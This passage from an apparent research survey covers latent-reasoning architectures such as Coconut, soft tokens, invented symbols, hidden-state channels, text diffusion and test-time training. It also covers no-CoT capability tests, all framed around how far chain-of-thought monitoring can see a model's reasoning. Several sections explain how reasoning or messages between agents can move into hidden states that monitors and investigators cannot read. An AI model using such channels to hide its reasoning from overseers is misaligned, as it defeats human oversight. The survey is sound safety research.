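The hidden chain in Ouro grows only over text that the model generates. Sharing one cache between loops while the model processed the prompt lowered its GSM8K score by more than ten points, so each loop still needs its own cache for the prompt. Sharing may not work at all in other models. According to Raschka, Nanbeige's developers also tried it, but the model got worse and they released it with separate caches.

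A model may not use a shared cache for long hidden reasoning, even if the cache makes it possible. Huginn and Ouro trained with separate caches, and their developers introduced sharing afterwards, so training hadn't taught either model to carry a plan from token to token in this way. Training with a shared cache would also be slow, because the first loop at each token would have to wait for the last loop at the previous token, and the software could no longer process a whole text in parallel. Reinforcement learning may reduce this slowdown, since the model already writes its attempts one token at a time, but computing the weight updates would still take longer.

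An overseer therefore can't work out a model's opaque serial depth from the number of loops alone. The developer would also have to disclose which loops' results later tokens can look up. Stopping early can also let an early loop build on a late one. When Huginn stops after a different number of loops at each token, some of the results that a later token would normally look up don't exist, so the software uses the latest ones available.

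Geiping and colleagues also tried connecting tokens more directly, by starting the computation for each token from the final hidden state of the previous one instead of from random numbers. This saved one or two loops per token and required no extra training of Huginn.

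## Experiments that replace written tokens with hidden states or invented symbols

A looped transformer with a separate cache for each loop has a hidden chain of limited length, no matter how much text it writes. That limit disappears if the final hidden state of one pass becomes the input to the next. Each reasoning step then lengthens the hidden chain by another run through all the layers.

Several groups have trained models that work fully or partly this way. The input returned to the bottom layer may be a hidden state, a mixture of words, an invented symbol, or a hidden state together with an ordinary token.

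### How Coconut works

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method called Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". They worked at Meta and the University of California San Diego. A Coconut model answers a question in four steps:

1. The software puts a marker after the question that switches the model to hidden mode.
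2. The model runs a forward pass. Instead of sampling a token, the software takes the final hidden state and feeds it in at the bottom, where a token's embedding would normally go.
3. The software repeats this a fixed number of times, for example six times for school mathematics.
4. A second marker ends hidden mode, and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

A hidden state can serve as input because it has the same length as an embedding, but a pretrained model has never received one as input and can't use it. Hao and colleagues therefore trained the model in stages on worked solutions. At first it learned to write out every step. Then they replaced the first written step of each solution with two hidden steps, and later did the same with the second and third. In the last stage they deleted any written steps that were left. They trained the model only to predict the remaining text,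 so the hidden steps didn't have to resemble the sentences they replaced.

No sampling happens between the hidden steps, so backpropagation can run from an error in the answer back through all of them. Under Redwood Research's condition on backpropagation, these steps therefore don't count as readable.

Training this way is slow because the hidden steps can't run in parallel. Each one depends on the result of the one before, so an example with six hidden steps takes seven forward passes in sequence.

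### Where Coconut won and lost

Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on GSM8K and on two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories. The harder set, ProsQA, requires finding a route through a network of statements with many dead ends. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
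| Answers only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Same stages, with pause tokens instead of hidden states | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the deleted steps | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |

On mathematics, Coconut scored almost nine points lower than written reasoning, though it used only about 8 steps and tokens per problem instead of 25. On ProsQA, it scored almost 20 points higher than written reasoning.

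Hao and colleagues attribute the win to the hidden state's ability to keep several routes open at once. They stopped the hidden steps early, made the model continue in words, and measured the probability it gave each possible next category. In one puzzle, after one hidden step, the model gave its leading candidate a probability of 0.33. After two, it gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch. They compare this to a search that advances along all routes in parallel, whereas a model that writes out its steps has to commit to one route.

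The table suggests that most of the gain came from the staged training rather than the hidden states. On ProsQA, the model with pause tokens did almost as well as the one with hidden states, although pause tokens are filler and can't carry a result back to the bottom layer. The model with nothing in place of the deleted steps also came close. Hao and colleagues say that computing capacity may not be the bottleneck in these puzzles.

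The GSM8K results are better evidence that the hidden steps help, since Coconut scored ten points higher there than the pause tokens did. But without the staged training, Coconut did no better than a model trained only on answers, so it had to learn its hidden reasoning from written reasoning.

Researchers have since used Coconut to train somewhat larger models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced it on GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to study how the hidden steps depend on one another. It also covered CODI, a related method that trains a model's hidden states at certain steps to match those of a model that reasons in writing.

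### Feeding back a mixture of words

*Soft Thinking* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method that needs no training. Suppose the model gives the next token a 60% probability of being "add", 30% of being "multiply" and 10% of being "subtract". Instead of choosing one, the software mixes their embeddings in these proportions:

next input = 0.6 × "add" + 0.3 × "multiply" + 0.1 × "subtract"

Models can process soft tokens because each one is a mixture that lies among the embeddings they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues report higher accuracy and shorter output on mathematics and coding tests, and say that the model explores several lines of reasoning in parallel.

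*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu and colleagues, 2025, partly from the Chinese company Baidu) disputes this explanation. Wu and colleagues examined the internals of several models and found that the next step depended mostly on the most probable token in the mixture. When they added random noise so that this token didn't always dominate, the method did better on eight reasoning benchmarks.

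If models largely ignore the rest of the mixture, a monitor that reads only the top token at each step misses little. But this finding concerns models that never trained on mixtures. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to soft tokens, which might teach a model to use the other components. One obstacle it describes is that reasoning can degrade or become repetitive when the mixtures are too unlike anything in the model's training.

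### Reasoning in invented symbols

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) of IBM Research note that methods based on hidden states have lagged behind written reasoning. They developed Abstract Chain-of-Thought, which keeps separate tokens but removes their meaning. They added 64 new symbols to a model's vocabulary and let it write a sequence of up to 128 of them before answering.

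The symbols start out with random embeddings, so the model first has to learn a use for them. Each training text contains a question, a written solution, a string of symbols and the answer. The model can attend to the written solution when it processes the symbols, but when it predicts the answer it can attend only to the question and the symbols, so anything useful from the solution has to come through the symbols. The model then practises producing symbols from the question alone. After three rounds of this, reinforcement learning rewards symbol strings that lead to good answers.

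The table compares this with written reasoning in Qwen3-8B, after supervised training and reinforcement learning in both cases. The token counts include the answer.

| Test | Written: correct | Written: tokens | Symbols: correct | Symbols: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.6% | 1,671 | 90.8% | 144 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 51.5% | 1,382 | 50.5% | 174 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.6% | 9,343 | 24.4% | 3,438 |

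Replacing written reasoning with invented symbols cuts the number of tokens used on MATH-500 nearly twelvefold and lowers accuracy by two points. Accuracy also depends on the order of the symbols. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled them, it fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, roughly the model's accuracy before any of this training.

The AIME result shows that symbols can replace a page or two of working, but gives little reason to think they can replace long reasoning. The model used at most 128 symbols, so more than 3,300 of the 3,438 tokens must have been ordinary text, and it was probably still working out much of the solution in its answer. The written reasoning in this comparison was also weak, because the researchers had switched off Qwen3's thinking mode. Models that write tens of thousands of tokens score far higher on the same contest.

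The symbols also limit how much information the model can return to its bottom layer. Choosing among 64 symbols conveys at most 6 bits, so 128 symbols convey at most 768 bits, as much as 96 characters of plain text. Ramji and colleagues suggest studying the symbols as a new way to monitor reasoning. They found that a few symbols became much more common than the rest, as words do in natural languages, but a monitor can't work out what any symbol means from this pattern alone.

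Two related methods turn written steps into symbols more directly. *Token Assorted* (2025) compresses the first part of a chain of thought, replacing 32 written tokens with two symbols in its main example, and leaves the rest in words. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation system that splits its written reasoning into segments and trains one new symbol to stand for each segment.

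### Carrying a hidden state alongside the text

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, kept the written text and added a hidden channel next to it. The researchers came from Johns Hopkins, Princeton and Microsoft. Their model samples a token in the usual way, but the next pass receives the token combined with the previous pass's final hidden state:

input = (*W*₁ × hidden state) ⊙ σ(*W*₂ × token embedding)

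Here *W*₁ and *W*₂ are learned matrices, σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token controls how much of each number gets through. The sampled token alone would convey less than 17 bits, and the hidden state adds 1,536 numbers to that.

Wang and colleagues point out that the extra channel doesn't increase the total number of steps. A model with 24 layers that writes 1,000 tokens runs 24,000 layers in sequence either way. But in their design a hidden path runs through all 24,000, so the computation no longer has to pass through the text.

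The trained models have 1 billion parameters. After instruction tuning, a model trained on 400 billion tokens solved 71.0% of GSM8K problems when it used the hidden channel. An ordinary model trained on the same number of tokens solved 68.4%, and one trained on a trillion solved 70.1%. On MATH-500, the model with the hidden channel did slightly worse than the ordinary model (45.4% against 46.4%), though a version with more feedback training did better. Using the hidden channel adds less than 1% to the computation needed to write a token.

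The model often wrote shorter solutions when the channel was on, but this effect was weaker after instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect that the ordinary written examples used in tuning trained the model to write out its reasoning in full again.

Related designs take the hidden state from other layers or add hidden steps between tokens. In *Latent Recurrent Transformer*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and two US universities reuse a deep hidden state from the previous token as memory for the next. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) extends this by running one or more hidden passes after each written token and feeding the hidden state from the last pass into the computation for the next token. With three hidden passes, a 24-layer model would run 96 layers per written token, and its chain of hidden states would continue from one token to the next.

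### Training in parallel again

Wang and colleagues train the full-bandwidth transformer by processing the whole text in parallel several times. This avoids Coconut's training problem, which would otherwise arise on a larger scale because each token's hidden state depends on the previous token's, all the way back to the start. The first of these passes is an ordinary one. In the second, each token receives the hidden state that the first pass computed for the token before it. In the third, it receives that token's state from the second pass, which already includes information from one token further back.

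After three passes the states had almost stopped changing, for reasons Wang and colleagues can't fully explain. They therefore trained on single passes for 75% of the run, on two passes for 22% and on three for 3%, which takes only 28% more compute than using single passes throughout. Without the three-pass training, the model became unstable when the feedback ran for more steps than in training. Including it kept the error flat through 30 steps.

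This also gives a rough idea of how much hidden sequential work the model does. Wang and colleagues took four solutions, averaging 420 tokens, that the model had written one token at a time. Three parallel passes over each text reproduced the model's keys and values to within about 1.2%, and the most likely next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. Opaque serial depth is the depth of the shallowest computation that gives the same result. Three passes through 24 layers make 72 layers, so on these texts the hidden chain was effectively closer to 72 layers than to the roughly 10,000 that the design permits. A model trained by reinforcement learning on hard problems could learn to use longer chains.

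The gains are small once the extra training computation is counted. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) at the University of Hong Kong and Yale trained full-bandwidth models with up to 4 billion parameters. In their smallest model, the hidden channel helped as much as 18% more training text would have, but it increased training computation by about 25%. Their own design, which lets every layer use the deeper layers' results from the previous token, helped as much as 38% more text, with about the same amount of computation. But using the extra computation to train a larger ordinary model worked about as well. The comparison may be unfair to the full-bandwidth design, because they trained it with at most two passes, which Wang and colleagues had found to be unstable.

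Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, use an existing model's predictions to prepare a state for every position in advance, so the new model can train on all positions in parallel instead of making repeated passes. The new model learns to predict both the next token and the next state. Their models, with 135 million to 1 billion parameters, matched or beat ordinary transformers that used the same amount of computation.

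### Adding a hidden channel to a finished model

Developers may be able to add a hidden channel to an existing model instead of training a new one. In *The Temporal Residual*, Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026) did this by giving a second residual stream to Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an open model with 4.2 billion parameters. Both parts of every layer read a weighted sum of the two streams and add their results to both streams. The final contents of the second stream, 2,560 numbers, then become its starting contents at the next token. The weights for reading the second stream start at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes them.

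The change adds only 2,752 parameters. After 5 billion tokens of training, the model scored 13 points higher on AIME 2025 than an ordinary version trained on the same data, and its contest solutions were 9% to 16% shorter. Training used almost three times as much computation per token. When both versions were fine-tuned with the same amount of computation, the converted model still scored higher on contest problems, but not on a broader set of tests. It generates text at 66% to 86% of the ordinary model's speed.

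Reinforcement learning was fragile because the model generates its attempts one token at a time, while the training software recomputes them in a few parallel passes and gets slightly different hidden states. In one run, training worked for about 100 steps, then accuracy fell from 76% to 13% within 50 steps. Saving the original hidden states and reusing them during training prevented the collapse. This fix is exact only if the attempts come from the current weights, so it doesn't fully carry over to setups that train on attempts from slightly older versions of the model.

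The 2026 papers make parallel training practical and offer workable fixes for instability. They don't show whether the methods are worth using at scale, because the largest model they tested has about 4 billion parameters. Cai and colleagues found that their method's lead on contest problems shrank from 7.5 to 4.2 points after reinforcement learning. Companies are interested even so. Microsoft took part in two of these projects, and the Chinese company ByteDance has developed a similar design called Recycler.

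### Text that no longer has to carry the reasoning

A model with a hidden channel alongside its text can store intermediate results there while writing something else in the text. The text may still be good English, because the model learns to predict human writing throughout pretraining. A monitor that checks only whether the reasoning is readable would miss this.

In an extreme case, Cai and colleagues trained their model on solutions in which filler tokens replaced part of the reasoning, then tested it on GSM8K with no visible reasoning. It solved 21% of the problems when it had to answer immediately and 40% after 1,000 filler tokens. An ordinary model with the same training gained nothing from the filler. Neither did the converted model when the researchers set the carried hidden state to zero, so the improvement depended on information that never appeared in the text.

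Filler tokens normally add no serial depth, but here each one lets the model pass through its layers again using the previous result. The hidden reasoning was still much weaker than written reasoning. The ordinary model solves more than 90% of these problems when it writes out its reasoning.

A model with a hidden channel may keep writing out its steps from habit, but propensity would be the only reason to expect this, since the necessity argument would no longer apply. The shorter solutions in two of these projects may be an early sign that some steps are moving out of the text, although a model can also write less because it makes fewer detours. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes chains of thought harder to monitor and suggest developing tools that read the hidden states instead.

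### Hidden messages and memories

The same techniques could pass information between models, or from a model to itself at a later time. Hao and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which language models debated one another using embeddings instead of words, and recurrent memory transformers, which pass learned memory vectors from one segment of a long text to the next.

If agents exchanged hidden states instead of text, investigators would lose evidence they now depend on. METR relied on the agents' written messages and notes when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. A log of hidden states would instead consist of lists of numbers. A chain of hidden states could also continue from one agent to another, so limiting how long each agent works would no longer limit the length of the chain.

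How much an investigator could recover would depend on what the developer keeps. In a full-bandwidth transformer, the prompt and the sampled tokens determine the hidden states, so anyone with the weights and the complete text can rerun the model and recover close copies, as Wang and colleagues did for their four solutions. Investigators could then study the states, though not read them. If an agent's memory outlasts the conversations that produced it, or if it receives messages from an agent whose inputs nobody saved, rerunning the model on the surviving text won't reproduce the hidden states, and the developer would have to store them.

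## Experiments with text diffusion, recurrent memory and weights updated during use

Researchers who feed hidden states back into a model mostly want it to reason better or with fewer words. Three other changes to the transformer have more practical aims. Text diffusion makes a model write faster, while recurrent memory and test-time training reduce the computation needed to process long texts. All three also change how much serial computation a model can do between readable results, though by very different amounts.

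### Writing by filling in blanks

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model called LLaDA to restore missing words. For each training text, the software draws a random number *t* between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a blank with probability *t*. The model predicts all the missing tokens at once, and training minimises

loss = −(1/*t*) × Σ log *p*(correct token | text with blanks)

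where the sum runs over the blanks. Dividing by *t* compensates for the smaller number of blanks when *t* is low. Since *t* can be close to 1, the model also practises on texts that are almost entirely blank, which prepares it to write from scratch.

To write an answer of eight tokens in four rounds, it works like this:

1. The software puts eight blanks after the prompt.
2. The model runs one forward pass and predicts a token for every blank.
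3. The software keeps the two predictions with the highest probability and turns the other six back into blanks.
4. The next rounds repeat this, each adding two tokens, until no blanks are left.

Only tokens and blanks pass from one round to the next. If the model gives a blank a 55% probability of being "Paris" and 45% of being "Lyon", and the software discards the guess, the model gets a plain blank there in the next round and has to start again. LLaDA doesn't keep a KV cache either, because every position attends to the text on both sides, so a new token anywhere changes the hidden states everywhere. Its opaque serial depth is therefore that of a single forward pass. The same is true of Dream, a similar model whose developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model.

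LLaDA, trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, roughly matched Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion, on a broad knowledge test (65.9% against 65.4%). It did worse on a set of hard reasoning tasks (49.8% against 57.6%). *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA still trailed Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, and presents a successor that scores higher on average than earlier diffusion language models, including Dream.

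Researchers have also applied reinforcement learning to LLaDA, which substantially improved its mathematical and logical reasoning, according to *Speed Always Wins* (2025), a survey of efficient architectures. In *LLaDA2.0* (2025), a project led by the Chinese company Ant Group, Bie, Cao and colleagues scaled the approach up to 100 billion parameters.

### Drafts with a hidden channel

Throwing away every uncertain guess is wasteful. Zheng, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Augmented Discrete Diffusion model for Categorical Generative Modeling*, call the result an "information void". Their method, CADD, was developed at Apple and gives each blank a list of numbers as well. In training, the list is a noisy version of the missing token's embedding:

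list = √*g* × embedding + √(1 − *g*) × random noise

Here *g* falls from 1 towards 0 the longer the token has been missing. When the model generates text, the correct embedding isn't available, so the software builds the list from the model's latest prediction. A blank can then hold a hint that the word is probably a French city.

Zheng and colleagues report that their method produces better text, code and images than using blanks alone. They say developers can fine-tune an existing blank-filling model to use the method with little compute. So a model that passes only tokens between rounds could gain a hidden channel late in its development.

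Other models don't use tokens until the end of generation. *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) describes how these models represent words as embeddings and add the same kind of noise that image generators use. The models' intermediate states often don't correspond to any valid text.

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, combines a visible draft with a hidden channel. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* and Engels and colleagues describe the procedure:

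1. The software fills a "canvas" of 256 positions with random tokens.
2. The model computes a probability for every possible token at every position, and the software draws one token for each.
3. The software keeps the tokens the model is confident about and replaces the rest with new random ones. A token it has kept can still change later, whereas in LLaDA it would be final.
4. For each position, the software also mixes the embeddings of all possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities. A small feed-forward block transforms this mixture, and the result is added to the draft token's embedding in the next round.

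The mixtures resemble those of Soft Thinking, but DiffusionGemma learned to use them in training. Because of these mixtures, DiffusionGemma's calculated depth depends heavily on whether people can read what passes between rounds.

The hidden channel ends with each canvas. Once the draft has settled, the model processes the finished 256 tokens as ordinary text and starts a new canvas. A 20,000-token chain of thought would need about 78 canvases, and no mixtures would pass from one to the next.

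### What the speed costs

DiffusionGemma usually finishes a 256-token canvas in 12 to 16 rounds, so it produces 16 to 21 tokens per forward pass. An ordinary model would need 256 sequential passes for the same text. Diffusion therefore takes fewer serial steps in total, but it can run 12 or more passes between readable results, compared with one for an ordinary model.

Google says the method can generate text four times as fast as an ordinary language model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google open-sources speedy DiffusionGemma text diffusion model* (2026). NVIDIA reports more than 1,100 tokens per second on one of its H100 chips when few users share the chip. DiffusionGemma scored 77.6% on MMLU Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 82.6% for Gemma 4, according to Google figures reported by the digital agency Digital Applied (2026).

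Diffusion is faster because it uses hardware that would otherwise sit idle. With a single user, a chip spends most of its time loading the model's weights from memory, which takes about as long for one token as for 256. But a company with many users can already use each load to compute one token for each of 256 users. Diffusion mainly helps individual users who want a fast reply, so operators of busy data centres have less reason to switch.

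### Why a readable draft can be hard to follow

In an ordinary chain of thought, each token can depend only on the tokens before it, but text diffusion removes this restriction. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to state the answer before the reasoning. By the fourth round, its leading answer was 9. Over the next three rounds, it worked out the square roots of both limits further down the text, then changed the answer to 8.

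Someone who sees only the final text could easily assume that an explanation placed after the answer played no part in producing it, as would be true of an ordinary model. Here the explanation apparently did produce the answer. A monitor could see this in the drafts, but it would have to compare them round by round, and the early ones consist partly of random tokens.

The drafts can also contain several texts at once. One round earlier in the same example, the model was split about equally between a one-digit and a two-digit answer. A two-digit answer would push the following words along by one place, so each of those positions held a mixture of two versions of the sentence. Engels and colleagues found such mixtures only where the versions differed in spacing, not in ideas, but they warn that it may be hard to tell which words belong to the same version.

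Sometimes a necessary step disappears from the finished text. In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the next numbers, and then replaced it. A monitor would need the saved drafts to find the 3.

This hasn't yet made DiffusionGemma noticeably harder to monitor. On tests adapted from OpenAI's suite, monitors did about as well with its finished text as with Gemma 4's, even though it wrote shorter chains of thought. The tests were not especially demanding for diffusion, because the reasoning ran sequentially across many canvases. Engels and colleagues also had to leave out several tests because at least one model didn't react enough to the change in its prompt, and another because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved.

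Sheffield and colleagues expect text diffusion to produce much less legible reasoning than an ordinary chain of thought, especially after a lot of reinforcement learning, but LLaDA and Dream are still shallow by their measure. They consider a stricter rule that would let a model output only a little text per pass. A sentence at a time would be fine, but 10,000 tokens would be a concern.

### Memory of a fixed size

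Attention takes more computation per token as a text grows, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. A recurrent layer instead keeps a memory of fixed size, so the computation per token stays the same however long the text gets.

Mamba updates its memory with the multiply-and-add step described in the section on theorems. It multiplies each number in the memory by its own factor, which determines how much of the old value stays. The factors depend partly on the current token, so the model can learn to retain a name while filler words fade.

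DeltaNet's memory is a table of numbers, *W*, that links keys to values. For each token, the layer computes a key *k* and a value *v*, much as attention does, and corrects the table:

*W*new = *W* − η (*W k* − *v*) *k*ᵀ

*W k* is the value the table currently returns for this key, so the term in brackets is the error, and η sets how much of it to correct. Suppose a text says that a room has 4 chairs and later that it has 7. If both statements have the same key (of length 1) and η is 1, the table returns 7 after the second update. A simpler design called linear attention only adds new values to old ones, so it would return 11.

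As in Mamba, this chain of updates has a parallel shortcut, because the formula is equivalent to *W*new = *W M* + *N*, where *M* and *N* depend only on the current token's key and value, not on the table. Two updates in a row then give

(*W M*₁ + *N*₁) *M*₂ + *N*₂ = *W* (*M*₁*M*₂) + (*N*₁*M*₂ + *N*₂)

which again has the form "multiply, then add". The software can therefore merge updates in pairs, as with the lists of swaps. In Mamba, each merger only multiplies and adds individual numbers. In DeltaNet, it multiplies whole tables, which involves long sums and takes more steps per round. That is why DeltaNet variants add somewhat more depth, as in Kimi-K3, but nowhere near as much as hidden-state feedback.

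The saving comes with worse recall. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of model with 3 billion parameters and tested whether they could find a passkey hidden in a long text. Every model in the table except the full-attention one could attend directly to only about the last 8,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of passkeys found.

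| Text length in tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| 8K window only | 100 | 50 | 26 | 13 | 7 |
| Window and Mamba 2 | 99 | 49 | 26 | 13 | 7 |
| Window and Gated DeltaNet | 100 | 50 | 26 | 13 | 7 |

The recurrent models did no better than the window-only model, and the scores tracked the share of the text that the window covered. The recurrent memories apparently kept nothing useful about the passkey. Some developers therefore combine recurrent layers with full-attention layers.

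### Training while reading

DeltaNet's correction is a small training step that moves *W* in the direction that most reduces the squared error between *W k* and *v*. Test-time training makes similar updates to a larger part of the model, such as its feed-forward blocks.

The simplest version, dynamic evaluation, applies ordinary training to the text the model is reading. After each token, it changes the weights *W* by

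*Wₜ* = *Wₜ*₋₁ − η ∇*ℓₜ*(*Wₜ*₋₁)

where *ℓₜ* measures how badly the model predicted token *t*. Its weakness is that the starting weights, *W*₀, come from training that took no account of the later updates. Tandon and colleagues address this in a method called TTT-E2E by using two loops. The inner loop updates the weights as above. The outer loop, which runs only during training, adjusts *W*₀ to minimise

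*ℓ*₁(*W*₀) + *ℓ*₂(*W*₁) + … + *ℓ_T*(*W_T*₋₁)

Each prediction is thus scored with the weights the model will have at that point. The outer loop has to backpropagate through the updates to work out how a change in *W*₀ affects later losses. This trains the model to make updates that improve its later predictions.

The first experiment used a toy model without attention, which could otherwise remember only the current token. Plain gradient steps barely helped, but with the outer loop, the model predicted text almost as well as a transformer with full attention.

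The full-size version has an 8K attention window and updates its weights about once every thousand tokens, changing only feed-forward blocks in the top quarter of its layers. At 3 billion parameters, it predicted text slightly better than full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, while Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind on long texts. It also processed the longest texts 2.7 times as fast as full attention. But part of its lead appeared before the first update, so not all of it came from memory. It retrieved only 6% of the passkeys at 128,000 tokens, and training on short texts took 3.4 times as long as for an ordinary transformer.

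Test-time training may also replace some written reasoning. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Bansal and colleagues that, on long texts, updating a model's weights can be a better use of computation than generating more reasoning tokens. The paper's own method has a model pick out relevant passages and then trains it on them. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, generated easier variants of each problem and trained on them by reinforcement learning.

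### Do weight updates count as hidden reasoning?

Tandon and colleagues describe the updated weights as a long-term memory that compresses what the model has read. Sheffield and colleagues count the updates as opaque steps, because they can carry results from the top of the model back to lower layers without passing through text. The model also updates its weights on text it has written, so these opaque steps could continue throughout a long chain of thought.

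The design determines how far this extends the hidden chain. In a 24-layer version of TTT-E2E, updates change weights only in the top six layers. The error signal passes back through those six layers and the next batch of tokens passes forward through them, so each update adds roughly 12 layers to the chain. Over 128,000 tokens, the chain grows to about 1,500 layers, compared with 24 without updates and about three million if every token passed its final hidden state to the next. Pairwise merging probably can't shorten this chain much, because the updates go through nonlinear layers.

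Sheffield and colleagues think there is "room for debate" about plain gradient steps. These could also carry hidden results, but no training signal passes back through the updates to teach the model to use them that way. One could argue that a model is unlikely to discover this by itself, so a reasonable definition might allow such updates. They would not make the same exception for TTT-E2E, because its outer loop directly rewards storing whatever helps later predictions. They think that TTT-E2E, if scaled up, could become about as dangerous as hidden-state feedback that runs only occasionally.

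Whether updates add to a model's depth also depends on their timing. Sheffield and colleagues count training that runs many times while the model works on one task, but they treat a company's retraining of its model between conversations as a separate process that adds no depth.

So far there is no evidence that a model has used such updates for hidden reasoning. Tandon and colleagues trained the TTT-E2E models to predict web pages and books, not to solve problems in a chain of thought. The models failed to retain a passkey, which suggests that the updates store exact details poorly, but the passkey was irrelevant to the surrounding text, and the outer loop had done little to train the models to retain irrelevant details. Reinforcement learning on long tasks could reward such models for storing intermediate results in their weights.

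## Tests of what models can do without writing their reasoning

Opaque serial depth, which is calculated from a model's architecture, limits how many hidden steps the model can take, but the model may never learn to use most of them. Testers can find out how many it does use by having it answer without writing any reasoning first. Its score, called its no-CoT capability, depends on training as well as architecture, and outsiders can measure it even if the model's design is secret. The score gives an idea of which tasks the model could finish without leaving any reasoning for a monitor to read.

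Testers stop a model from writing out its reasoning by switching reasoning off where the developer allows it, beginning the model's reply with "Answer:", or showing it examples that contain only answers. Reasoning can't be switched off in Gemini 3 Pro, so Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, gave it 20 examples, limited its replies to 20 tokens and marked as wrong any reply that came with reasoning. He put the chance that reasoning he couldn't see had greatly inflated the results at a bit less than 10%.

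### Chains of facts

Greenblatt's questions link facts that models know from training. In one, the model must name the element whose atomic number is Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The model can't recall the element until it has the age, so the two steps are serial.

GPT-4 answered 9.7% of such two-step questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 46%. Gemini 3 Pro got 18% of three-step questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. When Claude Opus 4.5 could reason in writing, it got 96.8% of the whole set right. Models did better at adding up several unrelated facts, which they can look up in parallel, but the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected.

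Part of the difficulty must come from retrieving facts from the model's weights, not just from the number of steps. When Greenblatt put tables of all the possible facts into the prompt and repeated the prompt several times, Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-step questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-step ones, so it evidently has enough layers for four simple lookups.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) suggest that models may fail to combine two facts because the facts are stored in the wrong order. If layer 20 holds Tesla's age and layer 10 holds the list of elements, the model finds the age too late to look it up in the list in the same pass. They tested this by training a Llama model to store the first fact of each pair in its lower layers and the second in its upper ones. The model still couldn't combine them, so the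 order is at most part of the explanation.

Tests that use real facts can overestimate a model's ability to combine them, because the answer may have appeared in its training text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore exclude questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in that text. Balesni and colleagues instead trained models on invented facts about people's spouses and birthplaces. The models could recall each fact but did no better than chance when they had to combine two. They could succeed when one of the two facts was real or when both had appeared in the same training document, so tests that use only invented facts may underestimate what a model can do.

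### Planning several steps ahead

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used a puzzle that leaves less room for shortcuts. Several roads of equal length lead away from a hub. The model gets a list of the connections and the name of the last stop on one road, and must name the first stop on that road. All the roads look alike from the hub, so the model has to trace the route between the two stops.

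A small transformer trained from scratch managed up to three steps without writing out its reasoning. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4 managed seven with examples in the prompt. These figures are generous, because a model was credited with a number of steps if it reliably beat guessing for at least one number of roads.

The architecture probably doesn't limit the models to seven steps. With the doubling method for following pointers, seven steps take only three rounds, and giving the small transformer more layers didn't help. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B could also solve some eight-step puzzles after training on five-step ones, although they learned nothing useful when they trained on the longer puzzles directly. That training rewarded only a correct final answer, so a model got no credit for doing part of the tracing.

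Xu and colleagues see this as support for monitoring, because models may have to write out plans that they can't learn to make silently. But they cite earlier work in which small transformers trained on a mixture of easy and hard puzzles managed at least 15 steps in one pass. Ordinary training data also contains easy and hard versions of many problems, so the low ceiling may not apply to skills that a model can build up gradually.

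### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Some models score higher when testers insert meaningless text, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. Greenblatt found this in several leading models, and *Reading Between the Dots* found it in two open ones. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* and got mixed results. The table shows a selection of results as percentages of correct answers.

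| Model | Task | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Two linked facts | 46 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Three linked facts | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Two linked facts | 17 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Chained equations | 31 | 61 |
| Kimi K2 | Chained equations | 18 | 36 |
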